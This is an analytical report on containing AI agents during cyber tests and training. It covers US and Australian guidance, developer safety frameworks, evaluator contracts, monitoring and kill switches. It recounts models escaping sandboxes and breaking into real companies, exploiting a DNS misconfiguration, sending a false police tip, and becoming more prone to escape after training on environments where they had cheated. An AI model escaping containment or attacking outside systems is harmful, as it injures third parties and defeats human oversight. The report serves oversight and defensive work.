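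The ninth practice covers reporting to government. After meeting any legal duty to report, operators can voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it compromised. An ordinary breach report could accurately describe a stolen password without mentioning that a model under test stole it. Some of the legal duties are still to come, including a rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents to CISA. That rule was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

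The tenth practice is for operators to share details publicly, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The National Law Review also advises an independent forensic audit.

### What the agencies left for later

NIST, NSA and CISA leave some items to future work, including incident severity scores and using AI systems to red-team controls around critical systems.

The lack of a common severity scale is the larger gap. The agencies ask each operator to set up its own scoring, but also say that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. Until there is a common scale, each operator decides how serious its own incident was and therefore how much of the guidance to follow. The definition has a similar problem, since it requires "significant" actions but sets no threshold. Two developers could have the same incident and report it differently, or one might not report it at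 all.

### The Australian guidance

ASD published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November, less than a month after the US document. It covers tests of what AI models can do in cyber security, including tests that an organisation runs before using an agent in its own defences. It concentrates on tests that are higher-risk because the agent can run code or has access to tools, credentials or networks, or because the testers have reduced or disabled the model's safeguards. It does not cover agents in ordinary operation and refers readers to the joint guide of May 2026 for those.

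ASD lists four key actions:

- Carry out threat modelling, a structured attempt to work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.
- Limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that the operator can revoke quickly.
- Test the emergency shutdown, and make sure that operators can isolate systems or stop a test.
- Fix vulnerabilities, and use the lessons of incidents and earlier tests to improve later ones.

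ASD's warning against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards fits the events of 2026. Anthropic falsely told Claude that it had no internet access, which may well have encouraged Claude to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Testers often switch off built-in safeguards, leaving only the model's training, and in Anthropic's tests that training did not reliably stop models from attacking real targets.

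### How the two compare

The main point of both documents is that the test environment has to contain an agent whether or not the agent cooperates, though the documents differ in emphasis.

| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks; possibly deployers | Mainly senior leaders who authorise cyber tests and manage the risks; also security and technical teams |
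| Isolation | Single-use infrastructure and a strict allowlist where possible, a monitored gateway, limits on contact between agents | A controlled environment, based on threat modelling, with limited permissions and short-lived credentials |
| Shutdown | Automatic for affected runs, with a pause for similar agents | Operators able to isolate systems or stop a test, with the procedure tested beforehand |
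| Human approval | Senior leadership satisfied with the risk before work starts or resumes | Human oversight of testing, and guidance for the leaders who authorise it |

A bank that wants to try out an AI agent for its security team is within the scope of ASD's guidance even if it has never trained a frontier model, but it would probably not see itself as the kind of organisation the US agencies had in mind. The NSA has reduced this difference in audience somewhat by encouraging all organisations that use AI to adopt the US practices. The US document, however, covers training and non-cyber incidents, which ASD's does not.

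An operator could use both approaches to shutdown. Agents act faster than people, so automatic shutdown is the better first response. But someone has to know that it works and have the authority to shut the agent down manually when it doesn't. A rehearsal might have shortened the delay of more than five hours at OpenAI on 19 July.

Human approval can apply to a whole run or to a single action, and the US practices mainly deal with the first. Approving every command would be impractical in a run of hundreds of turns, but some commands are rare and consequential enough to justify a pause. ASD's July advice on agents in general recommended human approval for high-impact actions, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). Such approval would have helped when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to the public PyPI registry. Hardly any test should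 need a real upload, so a person asked to approve it could easily have decided to refuse. The harness has to enforce the approval, however, so it must be able to detect such actions.

### A worked example: the test that was not offline

Suppose a testing firm gives a model a capture-the-flag task against a fictional company. According to the prompt, the model has no internet access, and the developer that ordered the test believes this. But someone has left the environment's outbound connection open, and a real company has the same name as the fictional one. This closely resembles what happened at Irregular.

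The operator has the best chance of catching the error when it tests its controls before the first run. Somebody logs into the environment and tries to reach a few outside addresses by each available route. If any attempt succeeds, the environment is not offline. A simple script could run this check every time the environment starts. Starting with an AI system that looks for a way out would be unwise. Under the US guidance, this is acceptable only if the system can't harm critical systems, and an operator that is wrong about the internet connection is also wrong about whether that condition is met.

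Mapping the agent's communication channels could reveal the error at the same stage, but only if the operator examines the running environment, because a diagram of the intended design would show no connection. If an allowlist blocks everything by default, the error does no harm, even if nobody ever discovers it. However, an operator that is sure the test is offline may see no need for an allowlist or a monitored gateway, since it thinks there is no traffic to control. These controls protect against the error only if the operator applies them to offline tests as well.

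Several other preparations would miss the fault:

- Least privilege limits what the agent has been given, but the model could still guess a weak password on the real company's site.
- Single-use infrastructure would reproduce the open connection in each new copy.
- A statement of scope would repeat the false belief, unless it listed the permitted addresses and told the agent to stop if it could reach anything else.
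- The risk assessment and leadership's approval would both rest on the same wrong information.
- ASD's threat modelling would help only if somebody asked what would happen if the connection were open.

Once the run starts, a network monitor could raise an alarm when the first message leaves the environment, and an automatic shutdown might then end the run before the agent attacked anyone. But this too requires the operator to monitor a connection it believes does not exist. Monitoring the model's reasoning would probably catch the problem later, when the model remarked that the company seemed real. By then the model might already have scanned the company's site or broken into it. A canary inside the simulated network would be of little use, because the agent could reach the public internet without touching it.

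If no one notices a faulty run at the time, it can only be found later from the records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that buyers of tests ask whether the testing firm could identify the affected runs if it discovered a wrongly configured harness three months later. The US practice of keeping logs and environments makes this possible, and Anthropic's review in July depended on such records. But a run may have had an open connection that the agent never used, which the transcript would not show. To find all the affected runs, the firm also needs a record of each run's settings.

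The operator would also find the open connection during the checks before restart, which include confirming that allowlists and other restrictions work. But those checks come after an incident. Running them before the first test would take little effort and be much more useful.

If a tester finds the open connection after some runs, none of which used it, this would appear to be a near-miss, since a control incident was reasonably foreseeable. Under the US practices, the operator could voluntarily report it to CAISSI, and it should share the lesson with others that use the same environment. A report of this kind might have been the most valuable one in the Irregular cases.

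### Does the guidance neglect the victims?

The Mitiga co-founder who wrote the TechRadar article argues that the US agencies wrote for laboratories and left out the organisations that the laboratories' agents harm. He says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, while he counts over 80. About half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main audience.

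The complaint about the document's audience is accurate but incomplete, because the document also includes voluntary duties towards outsiders. Laboratories should notify affected organisations, share transcripts with them and provide a channel for outside reports. Guidance on running tests has to be addressed mainly to the people who run them, and a good allowlist protects potential victims more than advice to them would.

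Two more specific objections are that the definition excludes prompt injection attacks, as covered above, and that the list of places to monitor omits identity, meaning the accounts, access tokens and permissions an agent uses to act on other systems. The second objection seems fair, since logs on those systems provide evidence not written by the agent. The omission is only partial, because the practices also limit agents' access and call for revoking credentials, and the document refers to a CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens, as ExecutiveGov notes.

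His strongest argument concerns what happens after an incident. Under the US practices, a laboratory should revoke the credentials it controls. It usually cannot revoke those that belong to someone else, such as the exposed credentials that agents used against Hugging Face. Only the owners can deal with these, so they need to know quickly. Yet he reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach, and that Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days. Both of these delays were just short of that, but Google took about four months to confirm Gemini's breaches.

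The notification practice would not have fixed all of this, because a laboratory cannot notify anyone of an incident it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for months. For victims, the practices on monitoring may therefore matter more than those on reporting. When a laboratory does know of an incident, the problem is that notification is voluntary. Australia's government called the disclosure of an incident involving a government health website inadequate. A review of that incident recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits, according to Piper Alderman.

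The article's ten proposed changes would only partly help the bystanders it is concerned about. Many would have companies that deploy agents keep an inventory of them, monitor what they do and put notification terms in supplier contracts. A bystander has no agents to list and no contract with the laboratory. The proposals that would help bystanders are simpler, such as keeping logs for longer and making sure a laboratory can find the right person to contact.

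### NIST's plans for its general guidance

The October practices are part of a larger NIST programme. NIST Internal Report (IR) 8621 summarises the agency's 14 May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants, and describes what the agency plans to do next. The report's main argument, as quoted by MeriTalk, is that response procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI". A system can be technically secure and still cause harm through a wrong output or an unintended action.

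NIST therefore plans to revise SP 800-61, its core guide to incident response, which the October practices already draw on. It is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Control incidents seem to belong mostly in Part B, while prompt injection attacks would fit better in Part A. If NIST writes both, the guide would also cover the cases that the October definition excludes. NIST may also update SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, to cover the evidence that investigators need from AI systems.

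Two groups are to contribute to this work. Task Group 8, part of NIST's AI consortium, covers agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment, and its members include organisations that develop and test highly capable agents. Members gave feedback on the October practices, so the agencies heard from people who know how such tests work, but these people came from the organisations the practices are meant to guide. NIST also plans a broader Community of Interest on incident management, with workshops and practice exercises. It could give companies such as Hugging Face more of a say, depending on who joins.

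## What company safety frameworks require before and during a test

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By the time METR compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, there were twelve. They deal mainly with when a model is too dangerous to release and how well the company must guard its weights. Anthropic's current framework has no rule on containing a test. Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI now promise about test environments appears in posts they published after the break-ins of July 2026.

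### From threshold to decision

Under a safety framework, a company describes a capability that would make a model dangerous (the threshold), tests for it, sets the protections it requires, and has someone senior decide whether to go ahead. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's protections at this threshold include filters on users' requests and the model's responses, and controls against theft of the model's weights. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can continue.

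OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability. One is biology and chemistry, and another is cybersecurity. The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, but only if the model reaches Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks also match protections to thresholds.

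### The order problem

These steps come in the wrong order for containment, because the test result triggers the protection, but the test environment has to contain the model before there is a result. A developer testing whether a model can break into a company's network has to let it try, and if it can, the developer needed strong containment from the start.

This happened with Astra, an OpenAI model that was still unreleased in August 2026. Over a few days, internal tests showed large advances in its cyber abilities. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. It then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, but the tests that produced the evidence had already taken place.

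High capability is more of a problem, because a model could reach it and go through months of cyber tests before the rule above required any safeguards.

The same problem arises when a company uses its estimate of a model's ability to decide how closely to monitor it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped in July because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI needed a good estimate to choose the right protection, but it would get that estimate from cyber tests.

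Tests can also miss important behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. Anthropic likewise admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal how badly its models would behave in the cyber tests.

Developers can get around the order problem by assuming that a new model has crossed the threshold until tests show otherwise. They can also tie containment to something they know beforehand, such as whether they are about to run a cyber test with reduced safeguards. Either approach wastes some effort on models that turn out to be weak, but this seems worthwhile because the extra effort is limited to tests and doesn't affect every use of the model.

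### What the documents provide

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by misaligned AI systems and one for automated research. It has no threshold for cyber attacks, and all three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened during cyber tests.

The closest provisions cover a company's internal use of its own models. Anthropic recommends that developers monitor or restrict what models do inside the company once sabotage becomes plausible. It also plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work once models can automate research. Both measures would help during a test if the company applied them to it.

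Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports on its models' risks and protections. These must cover publicly deployed models and some internally deployed ones. A model that only testers are using might not count as deployed.

The policy has much more on weight security. At several thresholds, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that thieves could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. The security goal in Anthropic's published roadmap is "preventing theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models", which covers attacks on the model. The roadmap puts a model's attacks on others under its alignment goal, which concerns the model's behavior rather than its containment.

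OpenAI has a separate governance framework, dated May 2026, for complying with Californian and EU law. The framework's risk procedures apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get round human oversight. It is unclear whether they would cover a model in its first cyber test.

Anthropic and OpenAI published more specific rules after the July incidents. Anthropic's are in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and OpenAI's are in three posts: *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

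| Document | Date | When it applies | Provision for the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | High or Critical capability | Safeguards during development at Critical; before deployment at High |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Four capability thresholds, none for cyber attacks | Silent |
| OpenAI: research safeguards | 18 August 2026 | Strictest isolation for Astra, cyber models and all cyber work; monitoring of tests with tools for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above | Stronger sandboxes, network barriers designed to survive a single compromise, monitoring with alerts |
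| Anthropic: practices for cyber tests | 31 August 2026 | Cyber tests of models with reduced safeguards | Offline sandbox by default, a check before every evaluation, explicit scope, live monitoring |
| OpenAI: safety-case guidelines | 28 September 2026 | Frontier training by reinforcement learning | Structured safety documentation before a run continues |
| OpenAI: account of its risk management | 18 November 2026 | Research, internal use and release | No live internet in frontier training, layered isolation, a safety review before each new stage |

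The most detailed rules in the table are in blog posts, which is a weakness because Anthropic could drop a practice described in a post much more easily than it could change its Responsible Scaling Policy. Changes to the policy require board approval, and the company has to publish the new version and log what changed. Risk Reports partly address this weakness, because once a report describes a protection, the policy requires Anthropic to maintain it or report noteworthy changes.

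*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objected that the framework sets no level of assurance, meaning how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. Without one, a company could accept a sandbox because its design looks sound.

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No new version seems to have appeared by the end of November.

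### Anthropic's changes of 31 August

After its July disclosure, Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal cyber tests too. It admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In April the company had already begun a large security effort, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and setting its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Anthropic said this effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

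For its internal tests, Anthropic moved high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and built an automated classifier to detect when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent internal tests. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling, but found several misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a compromise of outside systems.

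Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.
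- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State the targets, permitted actions and network limits in the prompt.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if it leaves its scope.

These practices depend on the kind of test, regardless of what the model turns out to be capable of, so they avoid the order problem. Anthropic also wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, because such claims can turn out to be false, as happened in its own tests.

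When a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope, but it gives no standard for "reliably". It also did not announce any audit of its partners or any consequence for breaking the practices.

Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training too. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks, and flawed tasks can reward cheating. To study the effect, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside infrastructure. It misbehaved more than it had before that training, and more than several public models did. Another AI model simulated all the tools, so the experiment can't show what would happen on a real network. The result suggests that better training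 tasks could reduce how often a test environment has to stop a model, though Anthropic doesn't claim that they would make containment unnecessary.

### OpenAI's pauses and revised rules

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

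The new isolation rules address what went wrong with the package store. OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services and designed the network so that a single compromised service should not let an agent out. Its monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

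This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the models it watches. Constantin's description, "a fifth of the machine", wrongly suggests a fifth of all OpenAI's computing. The rule still depends partly on an estimate, because it applies to models of "Sol capability or higher" and someone has to judge whether each new model qualifies. OpenAI got such a judgement wrong in July.

Isolation failed again on 20 September, a month after OpenAI had announced tighter rules. A model in training exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and reached the internet. This time the monitoring system flagged the failure within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.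 OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

In October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without access to the open internet, using stored copies of web pages and simulated sites. Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access two weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes stronger containment for both training and evaluation. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they should be isolated from.

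OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research job, including an evaluation, within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system also stops model output if it fails. This should make shutdown much more dependable, but it doesn't shorten the time before responders begin stopping anything, which accounted for much of the delay on 19 July. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) adds that the job's own code keeps running after the model stops, so a script that an agent had already started might continue for a while.

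### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. OpenAI, which cites aviation and nuclear power as examples to follow, wants to apply it earlier, before a frontier training run continues.

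If OpenAI had needed a safety case before it resumed cyber tests on 7 July, the main claim might have been that no agent would affect any system outside the test. That claim would have rested on narrower claims that agents had no route to the internet, that a monitor would notice if they found one, and that staff would stop the run in time. Each would have needed evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out, a record of what the monitor caught in trials, and the time a shutdown drill took.

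The claim about the internet would have depended on the package store, which agents had taken over three days earlier. A reviewer who asked why the rebuilt store was now secure would have heard mainly about the flaws OpenAI had patched. The reviewer might still have approved the test, but someone would have had to write and sign a weak argument.

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September include several steps that would provide such evidence. Developers should have versions of the model in training attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They should also store transcripts where nobody can alter them and set up alerts that page a staff member and automatically pause the run. OpenAI also suggests tracking whether models recognise that they are in a test and setting levels at which a run cannot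 go ahead.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. New abilities emerge as models grow, so evidence about one model may not hold for the next. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented it.

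The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would leave out a separate dangerous-capability test. Control Room seems to narrow this gap, since the jobs it tracks include evaluations, and a researcher's job must be linked to an approved safety case when the job registers. But OpenAI still writes the case, approves it and decides what counts as enough evidence.

### The argument over voluntary rules

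The best argument for leaving containment to companies is that they can act quickly. Anthropic's practices for its partners appeared more than six weeks before the US agencies' guidance and ten weeks before ASD's. Companies also know their own systems and can use their unreleased models to look for holes.

Expertise is a less reliable argument than it seems, because insiders can be too ready to treat their current arrangements as necessary. In September, an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI complained on X about people who kept telling him simply to disconnect the models. He explained that training draws on many different resources and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. The difficulty was real, and outsiders may underestimate the work involved, but the following month OpenAI announced something close to what those people had asked for.

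A company that follows voluntary rules takes on burdens that its rivals can avoid. A rival can save computing power by skipping the monitoring, and can keep training instead of stopping for 11 days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He questioned whether the safety benefit justified the burden for a company acting alone.

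Anthropic's pledge to pause is an example of how this pressure can affect a commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) announced the policy's replacement on 24 February.

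The company's reason was that the overall risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak protections, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research: when it has a significant lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong protections. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

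This reasoning has some force for a long halt to training but is much less persuasive for containment. Checking that a sandbox is offline takes little time, and an agent that breaks into a company's server does just as much harm when a rival is also careless.

Keeping the old pledge probably wouldn't have prevented the summer's break-ins, since Anthropic believed that its tests were offline. The company also paused cyber tests in July without any pledge requiring it. Still, Anthropic can withdraw a central promise without any outsider's consent, as it did with this pledge. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Some changes tightened it, such as one giving the Trust power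 to approve outside reviewers.

Voluntary rules also depend on companies noticing their own failures. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught its incidents. That criticism seems fair for the time, when Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterward. The live monitoring it has since adopted should do better, but outsiders have little way to check.

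The companies no longer defend purely voluntary rules. In its policy, Anthropic favours having third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements. GovAI notes that company frameworks have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. If legislators copy the frameworks as they stand, the resulting laws may also lack containment rules.

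Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. A shared standard could reduce the advantage of skipping safeguards if the body can check what its members do.

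## Outside evaluators and the grading of test environments

When a developer hires an outside firm to test a model, the developer supplies the model and decides which safeguards to switch off. The evaluator usually gets access through an API, an interface for sending the model text and receiving its replies. The evaluator supplies the environment, including the simulated network, the tools and the targets. Isolation can easily end up being neither company's responsibility, because the developer can't see the evaluator's network settings and the evaluator may not know what the developer has told the model about them.

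In the Irregular cases, Anthropic told Claude it was offline, but Irregular's machines were online. According to Anthropic, either company could have tested the connection beforehand or read the network logs afterwards. Presumably each assumed the other would do this. Anthropic also notes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. Once Anthropic had removed those safeguards, outsiders depended for protection mainly on an environment that Anthropic did not run.

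Outside evaluators also work fast. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations. Different experiments use different settings, so checking one configuration may reveal little about the next.

Some of the gap comes from the reasons developers hire outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to build confidence in safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the developer's expertise. But the more independent the evaluator's set-up is, the less the developer knows about it.

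### What a contract can settle

Contracts for penetration tests, in which a hired security firm attacks its client's systems, already have standard terms. SC Media lists them as targets, excluded systems, credentials, stop conditions, what happens if the tester comes across production data, and how long to keep the evidence. These terms depend on the test environment working as both sides believe it does. At Irregular it didn't, so even a perfectly drafted scope would have left the connection open.

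Proof that the environment is isolated is better than a promise in the contract, which doesn't help much because it only repeats the belief. Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to keep the keys to the model's API outside the environment. A contract could also name who runs the check, which routes they try and who receives the result. Since the developer controls access to the model, it could withhold it until the result arrives.

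The same control lets the developer stop a run itself. If the developer cuts off the model, the agent can issue no more commands, whatever the state of the evaluator's network. Scripts the agent has already started will keep running on the evaluator's machines, so the evaluator needs its own way to shut them down. A sensible agreement would let either side stop a run without the other's consent.

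The SC Media columnist wants every run to produce a "receipt" that records the date, the harness version, the network policy actually in force, the list of targets, the model and its safeguards, whether other customers shared the infrastructure, and where the evidence is stored. Without one, an evaluator that later discovers a fault has to reconstruct the affected runs by hand, possibly after the logs are gone.

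Ordinary contracts are most likely to lack a term requiring notice of faults discovered later. Most incident clauses cover only the customer's own engagement. The columnist proposes a duty to notify customers of any material defect in a configuration, harness or shared service that their runs used, even if it was found during someone else's test. He would also give customers the right to have their past runs checked for the defect. The Irregular cases show why this would be useful. ITPro reports that the company's spokesperson described Meta's incident as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that others had already disclosed. Anthropic told Irregular of its findings on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about its incident on 29 July. That was quick, though it isn't clear whether any contract required it.

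These terms mostly help the buyer find out what happened. The columnist thinks it is better to require traceability than to require a vendor that never fails, and that may be right for the buyer. But a good record of the run is much less useful to a company whose database an agent has copied, so proof of isolation should come first.

RUSI's May 2026 report also proposed contract terms, including a security assessment of the evaluator before it gets access, notification of breaches, and access that expires. Its table assigns responsibility for each control either to the developer or to both parties jointly. Anthropic and Irregular had roughly this kind of joint responsibility. For a check that has to be done before every run, it would be safer to make one named party responsible.

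A larger omission in the report, which had thirty-nine expert contributors, is the risk that a model under test attacks an outside party. The report's matrix rates the risks of each kind of access an evaluator might receive, but for tools and network access it lists only hostile instructions hidden in outside content and backdoors in the tools. The report came out two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the developers don't seem to have been thinking much about this risk either.

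### What Irregular and its clients changed

Irregular disabled the faulty scenario and reviewed its logs. It says it is also greatly expanding manual review of what models do during tests and creating an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. When it published its account, it was still planning to document each test's set-up and assumptions with the customer, recheck fictional names before each run, and agree in advance how to share transcripts after an incident. It also promised a white paper on internet access in tests but gave no publication date.

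Security experts criticized Irregular's account. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that it gave no dates, named no one responsible for the fixes and offered no criteria for outsiders to verify them. He also noted that Irregular gave three explanations for the clash with a real company's name: human oversight, an obscure domain that the check missed, and the constant appearance of new domains. Rechecking names before each run directly addresses only the last of these. A second search by the same method would probably miss the same obscure website. The name would also have done no harm if the machine had really been offline.

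Some of the criticism goes too far. Irregular said that manual review is insufficient but still necessary, so expanding it was not the contradiction The Record suggests. The post also states that Irregular made sure affected third parties had been contacted, although the article faults it for not saying whether they had. Woodward's main complaint is still valid, because a customer could not use the post to check that the next test would be safer.

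OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August, in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, that Irregular had paused the tests concerned. OpenAI promised to review how it identifies higher-risk tests, agrees on their scope and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notification. These topics are nearly everything a contract should cover, but the post did not set out any terms.

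Anthropic's practices for partners are much more specific. They apply in full to partners that run cyber tests with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents, and external tests have resumed under them. In August Anthropic said it had "asked" partners to commit to the practices. In a later post about the models' behaviour, it described them as requirements for running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The stronger wording matters if Anthropic would withhold a model from a partner that fell short, perhaps days before a planned release.

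The practices may also be hard to fit into a 48-hour test. Anthropic says partners should ideally let the model attack the sandbox at length before any evaluation starts. An evaluator can't begin that step until it has the new model, even if it has already prepared the environment.

### Deeper access and the burden it creates

Developers are tightening the conditions for outside testing, but many researchers want evaluators to have more access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) makes this case at length. Evaluators often get only days with a model, and can usually see its outputs but not its internal workings. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

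Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model from information about it and time to test it, and combine these into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send queries and read outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and lower-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: limited view of internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
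| AL3 | White-box: full access to internals, including the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | Step-changes in capability, or tests that decide whether to release |

Giving evaluators deeper access to a model should make their tests less likely to miss a dangerous capability. Seeing word probabilities makes scores less noisy, seeing the model's internal activity helps evaluators attack it more effectively, and having more time lets them fix and rerun tests that didn't work. Deeper access can also prevent a poor test from making a model look more dangerous than it is.

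Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that giving evaluators deeper access creates security risks. An evaluator could leak ways around a model's filters, or work out parts of a secret design from the model's output probabilities. A malicious evaluator could use a model that doesn't refuse requests to mount a cyberattack. Evaluators that work for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another. To reduce these risks, the paper suggests temporary accounts, audit trails, confidentiality agreements, secure reading rooms and interfaces that allow deeper analysis without handing over the weights. An earlier paper, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), similarly argues for controlled access with layered defences against insiders and outside attackers. Charnock and colleagues cautiously conclude that the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks.

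Nearly all of these risks involve people stealing or leaking things. The risk of an agent escaping, however, doesn't rise consistently with the level of access. Even the black-box category includes models without refusals and tests with the filters off. None of the attacks in Irregular's environments required the evaluator to see inside a model. A developer that scaled its precautions to the three access levels could therefore apply the lightest ones to the kind of test that went wrong in 2026.

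Giving outside evaluators more access could help with containment. An evaluator with access to a model's internal activity could monitor it for signs of trouble, as OpenAI now does in its own research. An evaluator with three weeks instead of three days has time to attack its own sandbox before testing the model. The exception is access that lets evaluators train the model further, because that training could remove its remaining caution.

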